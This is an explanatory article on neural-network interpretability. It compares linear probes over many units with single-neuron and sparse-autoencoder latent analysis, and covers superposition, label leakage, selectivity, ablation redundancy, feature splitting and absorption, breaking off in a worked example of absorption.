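# Probing groups of units versus analysing single units, and the bias from choosing features with class labels

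## Neurons, learned features and probes

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers represent, for example which of a language model's numbers, if any, indicate that a text is in French. They can examine the numbers one at a time, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from many numbers at once. Researchers often combine the two approaches by using labelled examples to select a few promising numbers and then training the probe on those. How far any of these results can be trusted depends on how networks store information and how the researcher has divided the data.

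### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called its activation vector, written h. A neuron is one coordinate of this vector. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 239,616 neurons of one type alone, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

A vector of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a vector φ of length one. The dot product φ·h = φ₁h₁ + φ₂h₂ + … + φ_d h_d measures how far the activation h extends along φ. A neuron corresponds to a direction φ with one entry equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0.

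A concept, meaning the property the researcher has labelled, need not correspond to a single neuron. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and that French text shifts its activation by (0.6, 0.8). The direction of this shift combines both neurons. The projection of the activation onto that direction rises by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, while the first neuron rises by 0.6 and the second by 0.8.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts lie along directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat it as a useful approximation in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Simple linear classifiers recover many concepts, and adding a direction to a model's activations often changes its behaviour as expected, both of which support the hypothesis. However, there are documented cases of networks storing information in curved or otherwise nonlinear forms.

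### Which neurons are likely to mean something

Transformers, the design behind most current language models, keep a running total for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the total and adds to it. Leaving out a normalisation step, one layer does the following:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately, in two steps:

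a = σ(W₁h′ + b₁)

MLP(h′) = W₂a + b₂

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. The simplest choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The entries of a are the MLP neurons.

There is more reason to expect individual MLP neurons to be meaningful than individual coordinates of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why. If you rotated a space such as the residual stream and undid the rotation in the weights that read from it, every coordinate would hold a different mixture but the model would compute the same outputs, so no set of axes is better than another. Rotating the inputs to the MLP neurons can change the outputs, even if you undo the rotation afterwards. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If you first rotate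 (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A space whose own coordinates matter to the computation in this way has a privileged basis. This makes training more likely to align concepts with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that could preserve a model's subject–verb agreement when all other units were held at their average values. The sets were about 100 times smaller for MLP neurons, taken straight after the nonlinearity, than for the coordinates of the MLP's output, which has no privileged basis. With a better method of ranking units, about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B were nearly enough.

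*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hidden-state coordinates are as arbitrary as the rotation argument implies. The researchers matched each unit of one language model to its best-correlated unit in another, measured the correlation on new sentences, and repeated this after rotating the axes at random. Random rotation lowered the average correlation only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it did so in all 12 pairs of models. The original axes also gave much lower correlations than the best rotation the researchers found. Single coordinates of the residual stream therefore carry a little meaning of their own, which is more than the theory predicts but a weak basis for an analysis.

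### Three concepts in two neurons

A privileged basis draws concepts towards single neurons, whereas a shortage of neurons pushes them away from single neurons. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space. In the smallest interesting case, with three concepts and two neurons, French text might add (0.87, 0.5) to the activation, computer code (−0.87, 0.5) and legal language (0, −1). These directions are 120 degrees apart, and their vectors add up when several concepts occur together.

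| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for French | Reading for code | Reading for legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| code | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| legal | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| French, code | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| French, legal | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| code, legal | −0.87 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
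| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each concept's reading is the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction. When one concept occurs alone, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5. This spill-over is called interference, and in this case a ReLU would remove it. When two concepts occur together, each lowers the other's reading to 0.5. When all three occur together, they cancel out, and the layer's activation is the same as for a text with none of them. The arrangement works well only if the concepts are sparse enough that they seldom occur together.

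Neuron 2 activates at 0.5 for both French and code. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. Someone who saw only this neuron's activation could not tell whether French or code had caused it.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained a tiny network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

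Barez and colleagues stress that it is still a hypothesis that full-sized language models work this way, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. For example, two concepts in two neurons could lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). These directions are perpendicular, yet neuron 2 again responds to both concepts. Rotating the axes would give each of these two concepts its own coordinate, but no rotation can do that for three concepts in two dimensions.

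### Sparse autoencoders

Giving every concept its own coordinate may then require more coordinates than the layer has. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies them. It is a small network that researchers train, separately from the language model, to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few active entries from a large dictionary. In its standard form it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss that training minimises:

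z = ReLU(Eh + e)

ĥ = Dz + c

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … )

The encoder turns h into a much longer vector z. Each entry of z is a latent, with its own activation on each input, and the matching column of D is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction ĥ. The first part of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity with weight λ, so that most latents stay at zero on any one token. Researchers usually fix the columns of D at length one because training could otherwise reduce this second penalty by shrinking z and enlarging D, without making z sparser. Newer designs replace the ReLU with a learned threshold for each latent, or keep only the k largest entries.

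An SAE for the two-neuron layer could have three latents, with the three concept directions as the rows of E and the columns of D, and with e and c set to zero. French text then gives z = (1, 0, 0) and a perfect reconstruction. French text with code gives z = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The correct two latents are active, but the reconstruction is (0, 0.5) instead of (0, 1). SAEs only approximate a layer's activations, so they lose some of its content. Real SAEs are far larger than this one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries of about 16,000 to one million latents for a single layer of Gemma-2-9B.

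Training an SAE uses no labels. A person or another model names a latent afterwards, by reading the passages on which it is most active and guessing what they share, such as "French text". Neurons are named in much the same way, and "unit" can refer to either a neuron or a latent.

### Linear probes and their scores

A linear probe starts from the concept. The researcher collects texts, labels each one y = 1 if it is in French and y = 0 if it is not, runs the model on them and records a vector x of unit activations, which may be neurons or latents. The probe then estimates the probability of French as

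p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

This is logistic regression. Training chooses the weights w and the offset b that minimise the sum of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the examples, usually with an added penalty on large weights. In the two-neuron layer, a probe with w = 4 × (0.87, 0.5) and b = −1 gives p = 0.95 for French alone, 0.05 for code alone, and 0.73 for French with code. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe is right in all of the table's eight rows except the one in which everything cancels.

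Many studies score probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and the result does not depend on a choice of cut-off. The table has four rows with French and four without, which makes sixteen pairs with one row of each kind. If all rows are equally common, the probe ranks fifteen pairs correctly and ties on one, for an AUC of 0.97. Neuron 1 alone reaches 0.88 and neuron 2 alone reaches 0.72.

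A probe with many weights can fit accidents of the examples on which it was trained, so the score has to come from other examples. The usual practice divides the data into three parts:

- The training set fixes w and b.
- The validation set decides between versions of the probe, for instance between stronger and weaker penalties on large weights.
- The test set supplies the reported score, after all choices are final.

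Kantamneni and colleagues followed this pattern on 113 classification tasks, with at least 100 test examples in each. They note that picking the best of many SAE probes by its *test* AUC could have misled them into thinking that SAEs beat ordinary methods. Leakage is any influence of test examples or their labels on a step before the final test. It can also happen when near-duplicates land on both sides of the split. To avoid this, De Varda and colleagues, who also compared language models with brain recordings of people reading short passages, kept all sentences of a passage on the same side.

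### One unit or many

Single-unit analysis examines what a particular neuron or latent responds to and how the output changes when someone removes it. A probe on many units tests whether a weighted sum of their activations can recover the concept. Failing to find a French neuron does not show that the model fails to represent French, since in the two-neuron layer both neurons together do better than either one alone. Nor does an accurate probe show that a single unit is dedicated to French, or that later layers use the information. Barez and colleagues point out that a layer may still carry information left over from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses.

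Some methods fall between probing groups of units and analysing single units. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used k-sparse probes, which are linear probes that use at most k units. With k = 1, the probe identifies a single neuron. To choose the k units, Kantamneni and colleagues used mean-difference selection, which keeps the latents whose average activation differs most between the two classes. This method uses the same labels that the probe later predicts.

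Neuroscience has had the same dispute. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) recounts that the field long concentrated on single cells with a clear preferred stimulus, partly because early instruments could record little else. Later recordings showed that such cells are fairly uncommon in many brain areas and that cells with ambiguous responses often carry a good deal of information as a population.

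Suppose a team reports an AUC of 0.97 for "is in French" from a probe on 16 latents and calls these the model's French features. Would the probe score about the same on new texts that played no part in any of the team's choices? Do the latents respond to French itself, or to accented letters or the news sites that supplied the French examples? Does the model use the information the probe found when it predicts the next word?

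## What can and cannot be learned from one neuron

To support a claim such as "this neuron detects French", researchers usually read the texts that activate the neuron most, calculate how much more it responds to French than to other text, or remove it and measure the change in the model's output. Each method gives a correct observation about the neuron, but often one that supports a weaker claim than the one researchers make.

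### Reading the top activating examples

Researchers who name a neuron from the passages that most activate it often read only the top 20 or so. If these all contain "prime factors", the neuron seems to detect that phrase.

A neuron can seem to respond to a single feature only because it was tested on too narrow a range of text. Gurnee and colleagues searched the Pythia models, a family of open language models, for neurons that respond to compound words. They chose 21 compounds whose two words mean something different together than apart. For each compound, they looked for neurons that activated on the whole phrase but not when either word was paired with a different one. A "prime factors" neuron, for example, should not activate on "prime minister" or "risk factors". Many single neurons met this criterion almost perfectly, but on a much wider range of text the same neurons activated on many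 unrelated word sequences.

One of them is 70M.L1.N111, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter model. It responds to "prime factors" and "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant", among many other fragments. The top 20 examples show almost none of this variety, and they also depend on which text the neuron is run on. When the researchers ran it on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who had read only that list might well have called it a German neuron.

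Superposition predicts neurons like this one. There are far more common two-word sequences than neurons, and only one such sequence can end at any given token, so the sequences that share a neuron never occur at the same token. A sum over several neurons can still distinguish these sequences, as the researchers showed for "social security".

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which gave the problem its name, describes neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, that seem to encode one simple concept but actually encode something far more complex. The illusion arises partly from the geometry of the space in which BERT represents text, and partly because common text collections cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences. For instance, if a neuron responds to both dates and sports scores, a collection of history articles will show only the dates. The same illusion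 arises for linear combinations of neurons, so naming a direction found by a probe from the examples that activate it most is no safer than naming a neuron that way.

Even a correct description of a neuron's top examples covers little of what the neuron does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) studied the image classifier ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They set each neuron to zero in turn, recorded how much this changed the classifier's accuracy and loss on every image, and added up the sizes of the changes. They then calculated what share of the total came from the images that activated the neuron most.

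| Images, counted from the strongest activation | Share of all images | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 15 matters about nine times as much as an average one, but a description of those 15 leaves out more than 99 per cent of the neuron's effect. Some of the remaining effect may be of little interest, because the calculation counts tiny changes in either direction on thousands of ordinary images. The top examples matter more in later layers. The top tenth of images carried 39 per cent of the effect in the last block of layers, compared with 12 per cent in the first layer.

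A neuron's weaker activations can represent a different concept from its strongest ones. Neuron 136 in the last block activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as w₁ × dog + w₂ × pet, and judge the description by how well it predicts the neuron's activation on new images.

Work on language models has moved in the same direction. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that can give one unit several descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's activation patterns into components and revises the explanation by comparing it with the neuron's activations. On three open models, its explanations matched those activations better than explanations written in a single pass.

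A check that takes less work is to average the neuron's activation for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that seemed to respond to the names of particular kinds of athlete. Most responded to any word connected with the sport, and the hockey neuron looked more like a neuron for Canada.

They also found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of titles detected, was above 0.95. But paper titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations, and the rest were section titles. A dataset balanced between a feature and random other text can easily miss rare alternatives like this. Suppose that paper titles and section titles each make up one token in a thousand. A dataset with 1,000 tokens from paper titles and 1,000 random other tokens will include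 about one token from a section title. A neuron that responds to both kinds of title will therefore look like an almost perfect detector of paper titles, even though half of its activations in running text come from section titles.

### Measuring selectivity

A selectivity index uses all the examples instead of the most extreme ones. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted theirs from neuroscience:

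selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class where that average is highest, and μ_rest is its average activation over all the other classes. The index is 0 if the neuron has the same average for every class and 1 if it activates for only one class.

Suppose a neuron averages 3.0 on French text, 0.6 on German, 0.4 on English and 0.2 on code. μ_max is 3.0, μ_rest is (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.4, and the index is 2.6 / 3.4 = 0.76.

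A neuron with a low index can still carry a lot of information. A neuron that always activates at 2.0 on French and German and at 0 on English and code has an index of only 0.5, although it separates the two pairs of classes perfectly. Morcos and colleagues point out this weakness. They repeated their analyses with mutual information, which also counts information about several classes, and got similar results.

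A neuron with a high index can still be a poor detector. A neuron that activates on one French text in a hundred and on nothing else has an index of 1, but it misses 99 per cent of French texts. The index also depends on which classes the researcher included. If the dataset had contained no German, the neuron that responds equally to French and German would have had an index of 1 instead of 0.5. This is the "prime factors" problem again, since the score cannot reflect text that the dataset leaves out.

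The formula also requires that activations are never negative. This is true after a ReLU, but many language models use activation functions that can output negative values. A neuron that averages 1.0 on French and −0.5 on everything else would have an index of 1.5 / 0.5 = 3, which has no meaning on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Removing one unit at a time

A neuron can respond to a concept without affecting the output. Ablation tests for an effect by fixing the neuron's activation at zero or at its average and measuring how the output changes.

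Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether selective units matter more than others. They set units to zero one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with how much removing it increased the network's loss on test images. They studied three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer convolutional network for ImageNet. A convolutional network applies each filter at every position in an image, and a unit in these networks is one filter's responses at all positions.

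Morcos and colleagues measured the rank correlation between how selective a unit is and how much damage removing it does. The correlation is 1 if more selective units always do more damage, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if the order is reversed. It was 0.095 for MNIST and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, where the negative correlation came mostly from the early layers and the later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet too, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading, but they had measured selectivity only for whole classes and left open whether the result also holds for other features.

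Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit damages accuracy on particular classes. One of their convolutional networks sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. When they removed a unit that responds to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Such losses barely change the overall figure because a drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers it by only 23 / 365 = 0.06 points.

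For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. With 365 classes, the worst-affected class will show some drop by chance, so the researchers also rotated the axes at random and removed random directions instead of units. The drops in the worst-affected class were smaller for random directions, which supports the idea that the units themselves are specialised.

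Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to the overall damage caused by removing it, but found that removing more selective units tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, replied that this correlation was significant but weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. Zhou and colleagues also found that selectivity was a useful guide to which class would be hit hardest. A simple classifier given a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes predicted the worst-hit class correctly for 38 per cent of units in networks it had not been trained on.

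The two sets of results are compatible. A unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance to the network, but a particular unit can still matter a great deal for a few classes. Anyone who ablates a neuron should therefore report the damage separately for each class or kind of text.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can only show how a finished network behaves without a unit that was there throughout training. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, instead asked whether a network needs selective units in the first place. They added a term to the training loss of convolutional image classifiers:

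loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity index of the units)

Training minimises the loss, so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. With α = 0, training is unchanged. The researchers excluded the output layer because its units have to be selective, and they trained 20 networks for each setting. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network and data | Average selectivity, compared with α = 0 | Test accuracy, compared with α = 0 |
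|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.22 instead of 0.35 | 53.6% instead of 51.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.12 instead of 0.35 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | 0.5 points lower |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy for every network. On Tiny ImageNet, even the smallest reward reduced accuracy significantly, and a strong one reduced it to about 25 per cent.

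A network could in principle avoid the penalty by moving the same selectivity from single units to linear combinations of units. To test this, the researchers searched each network for the combinations with the highest selectivity. The penalty had reduced selectivity there too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the highest selectivity they could find hardly changed.

These experiments show that an image classifier can do without most of the selectivity it would normally learn. However, the penalised networks learned different solutions from ordinary networks, so an ordinary network may still use its selective units. The authors warn that the results may not extend beyond image classification.

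In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found that class selectivity in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet rose sharply at the start of training, then fell back in the early and middle layers. Penalising selectivity from the start made the final network significantly worse, but penalising it from the fifth pass through the data onwards made little difference. In the last block of layers, selective neurons remained important throughout training, and removing them did more damage than removing random ones. Many selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a trained network may therefore be left over from a stage when they were useful.

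### Why a small effect is hard to interpret

Suppose that a model continues in French only when a₁ + a₂, the summed activations of two neurons, is above 0.5, and that each activation is 1 on French text. Removing either neuron leaves the sum at 1, so the model still continues in French. Removing both brings the sum to 0, and the model stops. Ablating each neuron separately would suggest that neither matters, although together they control the behaviour. If the threshold were 1.5, removing either neuron would stop the French, and each would seem responsible for all of it. Adding the effects of single ablations therefore does not reliably give the effect of removing both neurons.

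Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found the first kind of redundancy in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. Six neurons in six different layers make the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured the effect of removing them by KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after:

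KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the original probability of token t, q(t) is its probability after the ablation, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The KL divergence is 0 if no probabilities change. If the probability of a token falls from 1 to 0.5, the divergence is 0.69, and if it falls from 1 to 0.01, the divergence is 4.6.

On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing all six neurons gave a median of 4.99, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. The researchers then tested keeping each of the 64 possible subsets of the six, on 100 prompts for which all six together were known to work. They switched off the other MLP neurons in those layers, except four that influence a large share of prompts.

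| Which of the six neurons remain | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| all except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| all except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| none | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect when the other five are removed, but removing it alone from the full group makes almost no difference. A researcher who removed one neuron at a time would have concluded that none of the six mattered.

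*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes a more drastic case in two small Llama 3.2 models. Removing one, two or three of four critical neurons did only mild damage, but removing all four increased perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) by five to six orders of magnitude.

Other groups have little redundancy. Shilov and colleagues also found a group that copies names, such as file names, from earlier in the text. Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. So a large effect from ablating one neuron is good evidence that the model depends on it in that setting, but a small effect may mean only that other neurons can perform the same function.

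Later layers can also hide a neuron's importance by compensating for its removal, which researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this compensation is present all the time, although the name suggests backup components that switch on when something breaks. The paper holds that later components respond in proportion to how far an ablation has shifted their input. Setting a component to zero shifts that input by a different amount than setting it to its average, so the two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same component.

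In the image networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average did significantly more damage than fixing them at zero. This is probably because units followed by a ReLU are often at zero anyway, while the average may be a value they rarely take. Language-model studies use both methods, so ablation results are comparable only if they use the same replacement value.

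### Neurons for French, Go and patents

Some single neurons do track a specific property, even when examined closely. Gurnee and colleagues looked for context neurons, which respond to a property of a whole passage, such as its language. They averaged each neuron's activation over the passage and trained probes that could use only one neuron. They found neurons for French, the programming language Go and US Patent Office documents.

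Averaging a neuron's activation over a passage does not show whether it responds to French in general or only to French nouns, so they then recorded the activations on every token. The neurons were active on nearly all tokens in their own context and on few elsewhere. Such neurons may help the model tell apart uses of a word that look identical. Many programming languages use the word "return", for example, but neuron 3108 in layer 6 of the one-billion-parameter model activates on it only in Go code.

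Ablation supported these interpretations. Fixing a context neuron at zero raised the model's loss in that neuron's context and left the loss in other contexts almost unchanged. In the 70-million-parameter model, with about 12,000 neurons, removing a single neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 per cent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with about 524,000 neurons, the increase was only 0.2 per cent. The larger model may divide the work among more neurons or have more backups for each, and removing one neuron does not show which.

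The researchers thought these neurons probably have a single meaning, but stressed that this is hard to prove. The French neuron also activates on French names in non-French text, and many code neurons do not activate inside comments. Whether these are errors or part of the concept depends on what counts as French or as code. A neuron could also respond to something so rare that no random sample would include it. To rule this out, someone would have to search billions of tokens, including the examples that activate the neuron most strongly in kinds of text where French is not expected.

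Researchers can reasonably report that a neuron activates on nearly all French text in a named collection, and that removing it raises the model's loss on French but not on German. Calling it *the* French neuron would require evidence that it responds to nothing else and that no other neuron has the same function, which is much harder to obtain.

### Neurons in recent language-model research

The dispute over selectivity ran from 2018 to 2023 and concerned image classifiers. Meanwhile, many researchers who studied language models switched from neurons to sparse autoencoders because they believed single neurons were too hard to interpret. Since the beginning of 2026, several groups have returned to studying neurons, mostly in small sets.

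Arora and colleagues found that the sets of MLP neurons that control subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B are about as small as the corresponding sets of SAE latents, and preserve the behaviour equally well. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output instead of the neurons themselves, which partly explains why they favoured latents. The researchers also found small sets of neurons for the intermediate step from city to state in a task that asks for the capital of the state containing a given city. Steering these neurons changed the model's answer.

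Shilov and colleagues searched for such sets without choosing the behaviours in advance. On ten million prompts, they estimated each neuron's influence on the most likely next token by multiplying its activation by the gradient of that token's log-probability. They then grouped neurons that were often influential on the same prompts and tested the groups by ablation on new prompts. A group passed if removing it substantially changed the prediction, and if keeping it while switching off nearly all other MLP neurons in the same layers preserved the prediction.

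Groups of at most 128 neurons passed in at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of the new prompts, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. Most of the groups have narrow functions, such as handling common phrases, suppressing particular words or formatting. The remaining 90 per cent of prompts may involve computations spread across many neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant groups. For instance, it covered only the last token of each prompt, so it could not find groups that work across several positions.

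Other work in 2026 makes stronger claims for individual neurons. According to Shilov and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues wrote concise descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger open model, and these descriptions predict when the neurons are strongly active. Cammarata proposes that many neurons only appear polysemantic, because the patterns they respond to are related in ways people overlook. This could explain a neuron that responds to both Canada and hockey. It is harder to see how "prime factors" and "Schönhe" are related, although the neuron that responds to both is in an early layer of a very small model.

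## Why a single sparse autoencoder latent can mislead too

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to find units that each have one meaning, unlike many neurons. People find learned directions easier to recognise than neurons, at least in image networks. But a latent that activates only on its concept can still miss many examples of it, and a second autoencoder trained on the same layer may not contain that latent.

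### Are learned directions easier to recognise?

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compares neurons with learned directions in two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images matched the first nine. The choice is easy if the nine images clearly have something in common. For each of 80 neurons per network, the researchers found the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions in the activations of its layer, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest on those images.

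In three experiments with 481 participants and 16,835 responses, people chose correctly more often for learned directions than for neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. However, participants could choose correctly without identifying what a unit responds to. For example, if a neuron responds to fish scales, its nine images show fish and the contrasting ones may show dogs, so telling fish from dogs is enough. In one experiment the researchers chose images that made this harder, and people still did better with learned directions. ResNet-50 was more interpretable than VGG16 only when people judged learned directions.

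These directions came from non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds activations from non-negative directions with non-negative weights. Colin and colleagues preferred it to SAEs partly because its results are more stable. For language models, they cite a much smaller comparison by Bricken and colleagues (2023), in which one author rated 162 units and found SAE latents far more interpretable than neurons. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) did test SAE latents in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, by asking people to predict where a latent would activate in a new image. Latents from self-supervised and foundation models were consistently harder to predict than latents from supervised ones, so the benefit of an SAE also depends on the network.

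The comparison with neurons used images from near the top of each unit's range. It shows that a unit's strongest activations have something in common, but not that the unit activates whenever that pattern is present. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) adopt a stricter standard, under which a latent represents a concept only if it activates reliably when the concept occurs in the input and changing the latent changes the concept's role in the output. When they repeated some of Anthropic's SAE work with public SAEs for Llama 3.1, they found latents that activated in unexpected ways and latents with similar themes that were hard to tell apart.

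### Feature splitting

To check whether a latent activates reliably, a researcher needs a concept with indisputable labels. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a prompt that listed some words with their first letters and ended with a new word, and recorded the residual stream at the new word's token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and looked for the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

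Each letter had only one or two clear candidate latents, but these did not match the probes' average F1 score in any SAE. The kind of error depended on L0, the average number of latents active on a token. In SAEs with a low L0, the latents had high precision but low recall. Most tokens they activated on began with the right letter, but they missed many others that also began with it. In SAEs with a high L0, the latents had low precision but high recall.

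Some of the misses have a harmless cause. In one SAE for layer 0, latent 7112 activates on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that begin with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, in which a concept with a single latent in a small SAE has several narrower latents in a larger one.

Suppose 80 per cent of L tokens are lowercase. A perfect lowercase latent then has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 score of 2 × 1 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.8) = 0.89. Adding the capital-letter latent raises the score to 1. Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by training k-sparse probes with more and more latents and counting a split whenever one more latent raises F1 by over 0.03. In the layer 0 SAE, adding a second latent clearly raised F1 for L and barely changed it for N. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs. Splits do little damage if the researcher looks for more than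 one latent, because each part is easy to find and name.

### Feature absorption

Latent 6510 in an SAE for layer 3 seems to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It activates on most such tokens but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can give its first letter. Instead, latent 1085 activates, which responds to variants of this one word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

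Latent 1085 also supplies information about the first letter. Its cosine similarity with the probe's direction (their dot product when both have length one) is only 0.12, about a fifth of that of latent 6510. But it activates on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other S tokens, so it adds about the same amount of the "starts with S" direction. Chanin and colleagues ablated the latents active on "short" and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared.

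In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over the direction of a more general concept, and the general latent does not activate on those inputs. The penalty on activity in the SAE's training loss causes this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", where s and t are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation for "short" is s + t, since the word also starts with S, and the activation for "sun" is s. One possible SAE has encoder rows s and t and decoder columns s and t. An absorbing SAE has encoder rows s − t and t and decoder columns s and s + t.

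| Token | Latents without absorption | Penalty | Latents with absorption | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| "sun" | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| "short" | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1 | 1 |

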